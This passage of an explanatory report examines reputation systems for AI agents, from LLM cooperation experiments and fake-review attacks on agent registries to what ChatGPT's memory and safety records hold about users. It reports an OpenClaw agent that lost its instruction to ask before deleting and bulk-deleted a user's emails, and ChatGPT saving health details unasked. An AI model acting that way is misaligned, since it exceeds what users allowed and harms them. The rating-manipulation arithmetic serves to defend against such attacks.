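Tewolde and colleagues got much weaker results from reputation. They tested six models together: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o. All but GPT-4o, which is older, date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. Each model was told to maximise its own points, and together they made over 50,000 decisions.

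The agents played four social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2. In the public goods game, three agents each chose whether to put a point into a pool, which grew by half before all three shared it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price took 2 points from the other. In the trust game, one agent decided whether to invest with another, which decided whether to share the returns.

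Each game came with different kinds of support for cooperation:

- **Repetition:** the agents kept the same partners and saw their last three rounds together.
- **Reputation:** the agents changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done in its last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's past partners, and so on back.
- **Mediation:** an agent could let a third party play for it, according to a plan that everyone knew.
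- **Contracts:** the agents could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Game | No support | Repetition | Reputation | Reputation, fuller record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
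| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| All four | 0.072 | 0.587 | 0.321 | 0.227 | 0.695 | 0.801 |

Reputation did better overall than no support, but worst of the four kinds of support. It made almost no difference in the traveller's dilemma. The 0.67 in the trust game, its apparent success, means that investors invested about two-thirds of the time. It doesn't measure whether the agents they trusted were honest, because the two players together earn 20 points whenever the investor invests, whether or not the other player shares.

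Reputation worked almost perfectly in a fifth game, the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues included for comparison. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch something smaller alone. Neither hunter gains by cheating if the other hunts the stag. With reputation, agents earned an average of 4.96 out of a possible 5 points, compared with 3.67 with no support and 4.79 with repetition. Records seem to work better for reassuring agents that others will do their part than for stopping them from exploiting those who do.

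### How the agents used the records

The agents mostly used reputations to punish. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in their previous round. They were also less likely to cooperate with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, which gives an agent no reason to earn a good record.

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2, which was also one of the players, classify the reasons agents gave for their moves. Agents cited uncertainty about the other players in 58% of decisions under reputation. They occasionally cited reciprocity when they kept the same partner, but not under reputation. Several of the standard learning methods Lin and colleagues tried had a similar weakness.

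Many records were bad from the beginning. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before anyone had a history, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected between 50% and 100% of the time. The Gemini agents then earned the least in the public goods game, about 1.01 points a round, compared with 1.22 for Qwen's agents. With the fuller record, Gemini with reasoning earned only 0.95, less than the 1 point everyone would have earned if nobody had contributed.

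Giving agents the fuller record lowered the average payoff from 0.321 to 0.227, the reverse of what theory suggests. That record shows whom a partner defected against, so agents could have excused justified refusals, as they would under simple standing. Shortening the ordinary record from three rounds to two raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.41 to 0.49. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly, and cite *The Memory Curse* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), which links longer recall in language-model agents to less cooperative intent.

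Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also fell, from 0.54 to 0.32, as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. No theory of reputation predicts that agents will cooperate less when the future matters more. The result suggests that these agents were not weighing the value of a good reputation as DeepSeek's reasoning model did under ALIGN.

### Selection pressure

A system that works with today's agents could fail once their owners replace them with whichever models earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increasing the share of those with higher payoffs. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the average payoff fell from 0.072 to 0.021. It rose to 0.992 with repetition and to about 1 with mediation and contracts, as models that cooperated badly disappeared.

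Tewolde and colleagues' general finding that selection strengthens cooperation rests on the other three kinds of support and does not cover reputation. The calculation needs a payoff for each combination of models playing together, but an agent's payoff under reputation depends on everyone it has met and everyone they have met. Selection could either strengthen or weaken cooperation under reputation. The public goods results are not encouraging, because the agents that defected less at the start earned the least.

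### Why ALIGN did so much better

The fairest comparison between the two studies is on the prisoner's dilemma, which both used. Average cooperation was 0.41 in Tewolde and colleagues' mixed group. In Zhu and colleagues' version with gossip, it averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 depending on the model. This gap is smaller than the one between the headline figures, so part of the headline difference comes from the choice of games. Three other differences between the studies could explain the rest.

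Defecting once saved an agent 1 point in both games. In Tewolde and colleagues' game, an agent punished for the three rounds during which its defection stayed on record would expect to lose about 2 points. In Zhu and colleagues' game, the messages were permanent and the benefit was larger, so an agent that lost everyone's cooperation for good would expect to lose nearly 400. This difference in stakes probably explains only part of the gap, because Tewolde and colleagues' agents reached 0.77 with the same low stakes and three-round record when they kept the same partner. They also did not cooperate more when more expected rounds raised the stakes.

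Zhu and colleagues' agents played with copies of themselves, which are likely to reason alike and settle on the same behaviour. In a mixed group, a few defectors can do a lot of harm. Tewolde and colleagues note that when partners keep changing, everyone else has to judge each dispute correctly, and one justified refusal can set off a chain of further refusals. Zhu and colleagues' test with one cheat shows that gossip can survive a single bad agent, but the other agents in that test all ran on the same model.

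**The meaning of the record.** Zhu and colleagues' prompts called the moves in the donation game "cooperate" and "defect", and the messages praised or condemned them. Tewolde and colleagues deliberately labeled the moves A0 and A1 and showed agents a list of moves and points, so the agents had to work out which move was the decent one and what a past defection implied. The record's meaning is the best-supported explanation, because Zhu and colleagues' test with digits changed the record but not the game or the models. Removing the agreed meaning cut average cooperation from 0.77 to 0.43.

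Neither study separates the effect of mixing different models from the effect of replacing written messages with a bare list of moves. An experiment could do so by giving Tewolde and colleagues' mixed group the kind of messages that Zhu and colleagues' agents wrote, or by giving copies of one model the bare list. Until someone runs such an experiment, the lower figures are probably the better guide to an open market, where agents from many companies meet and no one ensures that they use the same model.

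The results also bear on what a shared record should contain. A rating of 95 with no explanation, which the first draft of ERC-8004 allowed, is more like a digit with no agreed meaning than a message in words. If agents from different companies read it differently, it may do little to increase cooperation, though the agent it describes could still lose business because of it.

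## How are reputation systems cheated, and what protects them?

In the experiments with language models, each agent kept one name throughout the game, and ALIGN's agents could use their own experience to check the claims of two colluding liars. A newcomer to an open market has no such experience, and one cheat can open thousands of accounts there.

### Fake reviewers

In the ERC-8004 registries, an operator can't rate an agent from the account that owns it, but can put a little money into a new account and rate from there. Using data up to 13 May 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* traced where reviewers on three blockchains got their first funds and flagged those who shared a source.

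| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

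A shared funding source doesn't prove collusion, since unconnected people can get their first funds from the same service. But reviewers in the largest groups rated one agent after another, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like a script than like customers. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

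One rating is enough to manipulate an agent's score because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0. The registry would accept that rating because it sets no sensible limits.

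If the maximum rating is 100 and an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, a cheat needs *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings to raise that average to *t*. For example, an agent with ten ratings averaging 85 needs five perfect ratings to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that one perfect rating is enough to reach the target.

These figures measure how easily a cheat can change a score, not how much buyers lost by trusting it. There was little to steal, since the median agent on Base had received payments of only about $0.70.

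Using the median instead of the average would help, because a cheat would then have to supply about half of all ratings to control the result. The registry could also require proof of purchase. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. But a cheat who buys from their own agent gets the money back, so requiring proof would add little more than transaction fees to the cost of a fake rating.

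### Free names and the cost to newcomers

Under the beta formula, a seller with one bad delivery scores lower than a stranger, so the seller can gain by opening a new account, which is the simplest form of whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who invented illnesses and abuse to win sympathy in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved to other groups and did the same.

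If a cheater can always come back as a newcomer, a group can deter cheating only by treating newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick calculated how badly. In their model, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but players can change names freely.

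With permanent names, everyone can cooperate because the others can punish a defector in the next round. If participants can freely change names, the best the group can do is make newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with veterans, even though veterans sometimes defect against them.

Suppose that a tenth of the players are new each round, and that veterans defect against newcomers with probability *q*:

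1. Defecting once gains a player 1 point. The player has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, so starting again must cost at least 1/0.9, or 1.11 points.
2. A newcomer meets a veteran 90% of the time and loses 2 points whenever the veteran defects, so the first round is worth 1 − 1.8*q*.
3. A veteran meets a newcomer 10% of the time and gains 1 point by defecting, so a veteran's round is worth 1 + 0.1*q*.
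4. The gap between the two is 1.9*q*. It reaches 1.11 when *q* is about 0.58.

An honest newcomer then loses about 0.05 points in the first round instead of earning 1. The average payoff across all players falls by α/(2 − α), or about 5%, and by 11% if a fifth of the players are new each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. The loss looks modest on average, but honest newcomers bear it so that cheats are deterred.

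An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to stop rich cheats also keeps out poor people who would have behaved well.

### Honest raters who don't tell the truth

Ratings can mislead even when every rater is a real customer. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other publicly, and either side could wait to see the other's rating before giving its own. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.884 when the seller rated second, but 0.348 when the buyer did. Sellers who gave a negative rating did so a median of 0.77 days after receiving a negative rating from the buyer, and almost three days after receiving a positive one.

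Buyers who expected revenge had good reason to keep quiet. Two-thirds of the rated users had a perfect record, but an earlier analysis that Bolton and colleagues cite estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions.

RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, dealt with retaliation by hiding both ratings until both sides had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed. The average monthly correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Programmers also received fewer ratings afterwards, because neither side could now give a good rating to prompt one in return. eBay kept its mutual ratings but added a separate set that only buyers could give.

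Revealing both sides' ratings simultaneously doesn't stop them from inflating. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online labour market that already did this. The share of jobs with a perfect five stars still rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Workers may have improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written comments. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. By this method, more than half of the rise in scores was inflation.

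The same employers were more candid in private. Of those who told the platform confidentially that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker four stars or more. After ten months, the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings in batches, so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which rating. The private ratings immediately began to rise, while the written comments changed little. Employers were probably reluctant to hurt workers' chances of finding jobs; fear of revenge is a poor explanation, since the raters were still largely anonymous. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating does real harm, so considerate employers give five, which makes a four even more harmful.

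Inflated ratings can still be informative if there are enough of them. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model to eBay data. In that model, 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type with over 95% probability, but this helps little with a seller who has made only three sales.

Software raters aren't necessarily stricter than human ones, even though an AI agent has no livelihood for an angry seller to threaten and its principal may never learn whom it rated. RepuNet's agents preferred to pass on good news, and ratings in the Ethereum registry cluster at 100.

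### A score of what?

Software makes new names even easier to create, because an operator can copy an agent as often as it likes. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. Many earlier registrations in the ERC-8004 registries were placeholders with no working agent behind them. Reserving a name is legitimate, but an operator with spare names loses little by abandoning one.

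The opposite problem is that a name can stay the same while everything behind it changes. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the owner can rewrite the file that describes the agent. Ratings stay with the agent's number, so whoever buys the token gets them too. Some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had passed 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses.

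An agent's behaviour can also change in the middle of a task, even when its model, owner and name stay the same. *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (崔, 2026), a Chinese news report on trust in agents, describes an executive who let an OpenClaw agent manage a personal mailbox in February 2026, on condition that it asked before deleting anything. During a long task, the software compressed the agent's working notes and lost this condition. The agent then deleted emails in bulk until the executive shut the computer down.

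A score on such an agent could describe the underlying model, the deployment (the model with its prompt, tools and memory) or the principal. A score on the model would cover thousands of unrelated agents and miss differences in how their operators set them up, such as whether they included the reflection step that Kimi and Qwen needed in ALIGN.

No single score is good at both predicting behavior and deterring misconduct. A score on the deployment best predicts how the next dealing will go, and it should lapse when the operator changes something important. But an operator could then shed a bad record by editing a prompt. To deter misconduct, the score has to attach to the principal, who is harmed by a bad score and can't be replaced.

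### Weighting raters by their own standing

One defence against fake praise is to make a rating count only as much as the rater's own reputation deserves. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a system of this kind for file-sharing networks, where some users spread fake files. For each pair of users, the system subtracts bad dealings from good ones and treats a negative result as zero. It then converts each user's results into shares that add up to 1. Trust flows along these shares, over and over, until the numbers settle:

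new trust = (1 − *a*) × trust received from raters + *a* × starting trust

The starting trust goes to a few users whom the designers already know to be honest, and *a* sets how much weight it gets. Take three traders and let *a* be 0.2:

- **Dora** helped to found the market and holds all the starting trust. Her good dealings outnumber her bad ones by 8 with Emil and by 2 with Fay, so she passes 80% of her trust to Emil and 20% to Fay.
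- **Emil** has done well with Dora and badly with Fay, so he passes everything to Dora.
- **Fay** is a cheat who has so far treated Dora well. She gives Dora a thousand good ratings and Emil a thousand bad ones, so she too passes everything to Dora.

Trust settles at 0.56 for Dora, 0.36 for Emil (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.56) and 0.09 for Fay. Fay's thousand ratings of Dora have no more effect than one would, and her attack on Emil counts as zero.

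Now suppose Fay opens a second account and the two accounts praise only each other. Dora's score falls to 0.41 and Emil's to 0.26. Fay's own score doubles to 0.18 and her second account gets 0.15, so her two accounts together hold more trust than Emil. But even ten thousand fake accounts would together hold no more than this pair, because all their trust comes from Dora's good opinion of Fay. If Dora withdrew it, they would have nothing. Without any starting trust, though, trust would flow into Fay's accounts and never leave, and she would end up with all of it.

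Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks in which 40% of users were cheats who vouched for one another. The reputation system cut the share of downloads that were fake from about 87% to about 10%. Roughly half of the remaining fakes were due to ordinary mistakes, which occurred in 5% of downloads even when there were no cheats.

The method fails if one of the starting users is a cheat, and it is vulnerable to people like Fay who treat the right customers well. When the simulated cheats supplied some genuine files, they earned trust and other users chose them more often. In the secure version, other users calculate each person's score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so someone with enough fake accounts could take over the calculation. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making each new user solve a puzzle that computers can't, but that wouldn't work in a market where the legitimate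 traders are software.

The formula also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because it gives a stranger the same score of zero as a known cheat. The simulations included a 10% chance of choosing someone with a score of zero. Without this, new users might never have been able to earn trust.

### Capping the loss

Zhang and colleagues apply a similar idea to payments. In AgentValve, each link between two agents has a monetary limit, and a payment goes through only if buyer and seller are connected by a chain of links with enough of their limits unused. If honest agents have extended two links of $10 each to a cheat's accounts, they can have at most $20 at risk with those accounts at any one time, however many fake accounts the cheat adds. Each payment reserves its amount from the limit of every link on its route. Good or neutral feedback releases that amount for reuse, while bad feedback permanently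 lowers the limits by it.

That last rule allows a different attack, in which a malicious buyer leaves bad feedback to use up honest agents' links. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by making attackers pay honest sellers before routing payments through them, and by capping route length. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the calculated limits. Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is high for purchases of a few cents.

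AgentValve still needs trusted starting parties, and a new seller has to pay one of them to get a first link. But a reputation in AgentValve has to establish less than a public score does, because a buyer's agent needs to know only how much it can safely risk on this purchase.

Whether a reputation system can fully resist fake identities depends partly on how the attacker's gain is defined. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* revisits a 2011 proof that systems with three particular properties can't prevent the most profitable attacks. It shows that the result no longer holds when that gain is defined more rigorously.

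### What the new agent schemes prove

Companies and standards bodies are now building identity systems for agents, but these don't all address the same problem. It takes different evidence to show who an agent is, whether someone allowed it to spend $500, and whether it usually delivers on time.

| Scheme | Identity | Authorisation | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 registries | Prove which account controls a registered name, but not who is behind it | Don't prove that a person approved a purchase | Record reviewers' claims, mostly without evidence |
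| Ant Group's APASS | Links the agent to a responsible party | Checks it before a transaction | Monitors behaviour and keeps evidence for audits |
| FIDO Alliance's proposals | Would prove what the agent is and who deployed it | Would prove what the person allowed, and let them withdraw it | Would make actions traceable, but not rate them |

The ERC-8004 design also includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, which could supply the missing evidence about conduct, but nobody had put it into operation on the three main chains by mid-May 2026. The ratings are hard to compare because reviewers choose their own labels and scales. Some reviewers using the label "review" scored from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, while another widely used label records revenue in dollars.

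In September 2026, the Chinese payments company Ant Group launched APASS, a "know your agent" service modelled on the checks that banks make on customers. According to 崔, it separates an agent's fixed identity, its state while running and the party responsible for it. It also keeps checking during a transaction for signs that the agent has departed from what its user wanted. Continuous checking suits cases like the deleted emails better than a single check at login would, though 崔 reports only what the service is meant to do.

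The FIDO Alliance's approach focuses on permission. In an article for the World Economic Forum, Shikiar calls for limits that a person sets and can revoke, with every action traceable to a real person. A bicycle seller's agent could meet these requirements and still send out badly packed bicycles. Proof of authorisation protects a merchant against impostors, but it doesn't replace a record of past dealings.

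### When an agent's score becomes a person's

A reputation score can deter cheats only if they can't abandon it, so designers have a strong reason to tie each agent to its principal. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends limiting each principal's influence on ratings rather than each account's. For a company that runs thousands of agents, a record tied to the principal is much like an ordinary business reputation.

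It is different for an individual. Suppose the bicycle seller uses an agent to sell, and a model update makes the agent promise delivery dates that the seller can't meet. Buyers' agents give it a low rating. If the rating is public and the agent can be traced to the seller, the landlord's agent can find the rating and hold it against the seller. Replacing the agent won't remove the rating, because the link to the seller exists to stop people from escaping a record that way. People who can afford only weaker agents could collect more low ratings, even if they are honest.

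Designers can weaken the connection somewhat. A merchant can check that a real person authorised a purchase without publishing that person's name or attaching ratings to it. Friedman and Resnick proposed giving everyone one irreplaceable pseudonym per market, an early form of what are now called anonymous credentials. That would keep the bicycle ratings from the landlord, but the agent's mistakes would still count against the seller in the bicycle market, where the seller couldn't change pseudonyms.

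## What do AI assistants already record about the people who use them?

A marketplace records how people trade, but an AI assistant can record far more because people talk to it about their health, work and families. It uses most of this information to give better answers. Developers also keep records to decide how far to trust a user with dangerous requests, and some of these records are close to reputation scores.

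### How an assistant remembers

A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next. To give it a memory, the assistant's software stores text about the user and adds it to the model's input when a new conversation begins. For example, the model might receive the note "the user is vegetarian" before a question about dinner. The stored text can include short notes, summaries of past chats, and metadata such as the account's age and the device in use.

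OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024, in the form of notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT usually needed a strong cue to write one, such as a user telling it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes went out of date, so ChatGPT could still suggest Singapore restaurants after the user had flown home. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and records what seems useful. A 2026 redesign relies mainly on this process, which also revises old entries, for example by putting the trip in the past tense once it is over. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% and adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%.

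*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also carry information between conversations. It studies ChatGPT because ChatGPT has the most users and had memory first.

### What users can see and delete

As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the user's conversations, stored files and connected apps, such as Gmail, as sources for ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT may put remembered details, such as a user's location or diet, into a web search, so parts of the record can leave the assistant.

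Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and they can see which chat, file or email contributed to some answers. OpenAI warns that neither the summary nor the list of sources is complete. Deleting a fact is also harder than it looks, because it can be stored in several places.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The chat, file or email it came from |
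| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | Any separate saved memory that came from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and the saved memories |
| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops using memory to personalise answers | Past chats, and limited uses of context for safety |
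| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses access to the app | Conversations that already used its contents |

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described how the 2025 change to ChatGPT's memory took away his control over it. He had been able to read the old notes and delete unhelpful ones. After the change, he asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, his home town, which had come up in earlier chats. In August 2025, OpenAI added a setting that confines memory to a single project, so that unrelated chats don't affect conversations about work.

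### What 80 people's memories contained

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site where people sign up for research studies. The participants used their right of access under European data-protection law to get copies of their ChatGPT histories, then donated them. The researchers searched these histories for the technical message that ChatGPT logs when it saves a note. They found 2,050 notes, which they call memories, from 65 participants. In conversations that produced at least one memory, about one in eleven user messages led to a new one.

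Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "save", so ChatGPT apparently created the other 96% without a request. One of OpenAI's help pages, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, describes saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The longer page on memory says ChatGPT also saves what it finds useful.

The keyword search may have missed some requests, because the search terms Dash and colleagues list are English and 30 of the 65 participants wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed three requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have written more than four-fifths of the memories unprompted. Some users may have been glad of that, since a person who mentions being vegetarian probably doesn't want to repeat it.

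To sort the memories by content, Dash and colleagues gave them to GPT-4o with definitions from European law and from psychology.

| Content | Share of memories | Share of the 65 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Data that European law specially protects, such as health | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

The two figures for personal data are not very reliable. On a sample of 100 memories, two of the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time but matched GPT-4o's labels only 74% of the time. GPT-4o left at least 72% of the full set unmarked, so someone who marked nothing would have matched its labels at least that often.

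If the labels are roughly right, though, ChatGPT did not follow OpenAI's stated policy of not saving sensitive details unless the user asks. GPT-4o labeled 151 memories as containing specially protected data, mostly about health. Even if all 84 requests had concerned such data, ChatGPT would have saved the other 67 memories without being asked.

GPT-4o agreed with the researchers 93% of the time on psychological information, but the category is very broad. Nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded a "desire", which could be any preference or goal. Others were much more intimate, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions, or a user's loneliness despite having friends and family.

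Dash and colleagues also found that, on average, about 84% of the words in a memory appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. They misreport this as 84% of memories being directly grounded in what users had said. A memory that repeated an old mistake would have scored well on this measure. When they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

GPT-4o's ratings of how well each user's history supported each memory are a better guide to accuracy. It rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. At those rates, a participant with the average number of memories would have about three with little or no support. Some of these may have been accurate, because GPT-4o couldn't see uploaded files that might have supported them. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for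 bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

The participants were volunteers, mainly from Europe and the United States, who shared their chats, so people with more to hide may have stayed away. The audit covers only the saved notes, not the summaries that ChatGPT writes in the background.

Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a message before the user sends it, so that it reveals less. It can turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about how to quit. In a test on 36 messages, the researchers judged at least 87% of the rewrites to be as useful as the originals.

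Most of these memories are very different from reputation scores. A note that someone is vegetarian helps an assistant predict what they will want for dinner, but not whether they will keep a promise. Many of the memories do form a profile, though, because ChatGPT uses them to work out what a person is like.

### Judgements about the user

In May 2025 Willison asked ChatGPT to print word for word everything stored under four headings. It returned a long profile that covered Willison's job, cooking, fondness for pelicans, and interest in US politics and voting systems. The profile also contained judgements, such as that Willison "exhibits strong technical expertise" and often checks facts against other sources. Willison posted the full text on GitHub as simonw (2025).

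One line of the metadata labelled 30 of the last 121 messages (25%) "good interaction quality" and nine (7%) "bad interaction quality". The other 82 had neither label.

The line probably came from a real record. Language models sometimes invent text when asked to recite their instructions, but its percentages match the counts. Another line listed the account as active on "2 days in the last 1 day", so either the record or ChatGPT's copy of it contained mistakes. If the labels were in the text that ChatGPT read before each conversation, they could have affected its answers, but Willison didn't test whether they did.

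It is also unclear whether the labels rated the user's conduct or ChatGPT's answers. A "bad" interaction might be one in which the user was abusive, or one in which ChatGPT gave a useless answer. Rating ChatGPT's answers would be ordinary quality control, but rating users' conduct would amount to keeping a private reputation score if ChatGPT treated low-rated users differently.

OpenAI has rebuilt the memory system since then, and its current help page on memory does not mention interaction quality. It is unknown whether ChatGPT still receives such labels. Users can't find out from their memory summaries, because the summaries are incomplete.

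### Records kept for safety

Some records exist mainly to protect people other than the user. Suppose someone tells an assistant on Monday that they want to hurt a former partner, then asks on Friday how to find a person's address. Friday's request looks harmless unless the assistant has a record of what the user said on Monday.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or violence towards others. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations to withhold details, calm the situation or suggest help. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

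OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists about how long ChatGPT should take a warning sign into account. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time but did not specify the period in its announcement. If the period is too short, ChatGPT will miss a person who plans an attack over several months, but if it is too long, one angry remark or a scene from a novel could count against someone who poses no danger. Under the leading eight rules for indirect reciprocity, a party with a bad mark can clear it by helping one in good standing, whereas a ChatGPT user apparently has to wait for the summary to expire.

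ChatGPT's safety summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance in OpenAI's evaluations, but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The inaccuracies matter because OpenAI's announcement describes no way for users to read or correct the summaries. The summaries are also separate from ordinary memory, so turning memory off does not disable them. Still, a safety summary is a remembered fact rather than a score, so ChatGPT has to judge its importance each time and can take the circumstances into account.

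OpenAI also grades accounts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated as critically capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from "accounts assessed as higher risk", and monitoring systems check more of those users' past activity. *Safety overview* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained Astra to adjust its limits in this way. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same request because of their accounts.

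This rating is a reputation score, since it affects how much help a user gets. OpenAI doesn't explain in its two announcements what the rating is based on, how long it lasts or whether users can see it. The rating is easier to defend than the landlord's use of a bicycle rating to refuse someone a flat, because it restricts help with the same activity the user is suspected of. But a security researcher with a mistaken rating could get repeated refusals without learning why. OpenAI accepts that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

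A developer can also limit dangerous help without rating anyone. When a user asks Claude Fable 5 for help with a risky biology task, Anthropic's classifiers, which are small AI systems, check the request and pass it to a less capable model. This needs no lasting record of the person. However, an honest biologist gets the less capable model every time, and a classifier that sees one request at a time can miss a harmful project spread over many innocent-looking requests.

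Users face the most serious consequences when a company decides they have broken its rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag an account and trained staff then examine the conversation and any "patterns of behavior over time". OpenAI can ban the user, close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, which is a defence against whitewashing. Users can appeal. If OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police.

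### Proving who you are, and how old

Some users can gain access to more capabilities by proving who they are. In June 2026, OpenAI offered three levels of cybersecurity help:

- the ordinary GPT-5.5 model;
- the same model with fewer obstacles for verified defenders;
- a specialised model for authorised attack testing.

OpenAI considers applicants' identity and intended use, among other things. Biometric Update reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and that OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of their device. Since 1 October 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to have a hardware security key. Anthropic runs a similar programme. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* describes Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for selected defenders.

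An access level depends partly on trust but mainly on who people are and what they need, so it is closer to a permit than to a reputation. Applicants also know about it, because they asked for it. Those who can't or won't show ID stay at the ordinary level, however well they have behaved.

Users don't have to apply for age prediction. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day the user is active. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics users discuss. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the protections for teenagers, which restrict content such as violent or sexual role play. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra itself to apply stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be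 under 18.

OpenAI profiles users by estimating their age, but this isn't a reputation score because it doesn't predict how they will treat others. Users can see their age category in the settings, while OpenAI has not described a way for them to see its risk ratings. To correct a mistake, an adult may have to give more personal data, either a selfie or an ID document, to an outside company called Persona. Persona deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI does not receive it.

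### People who never signed up

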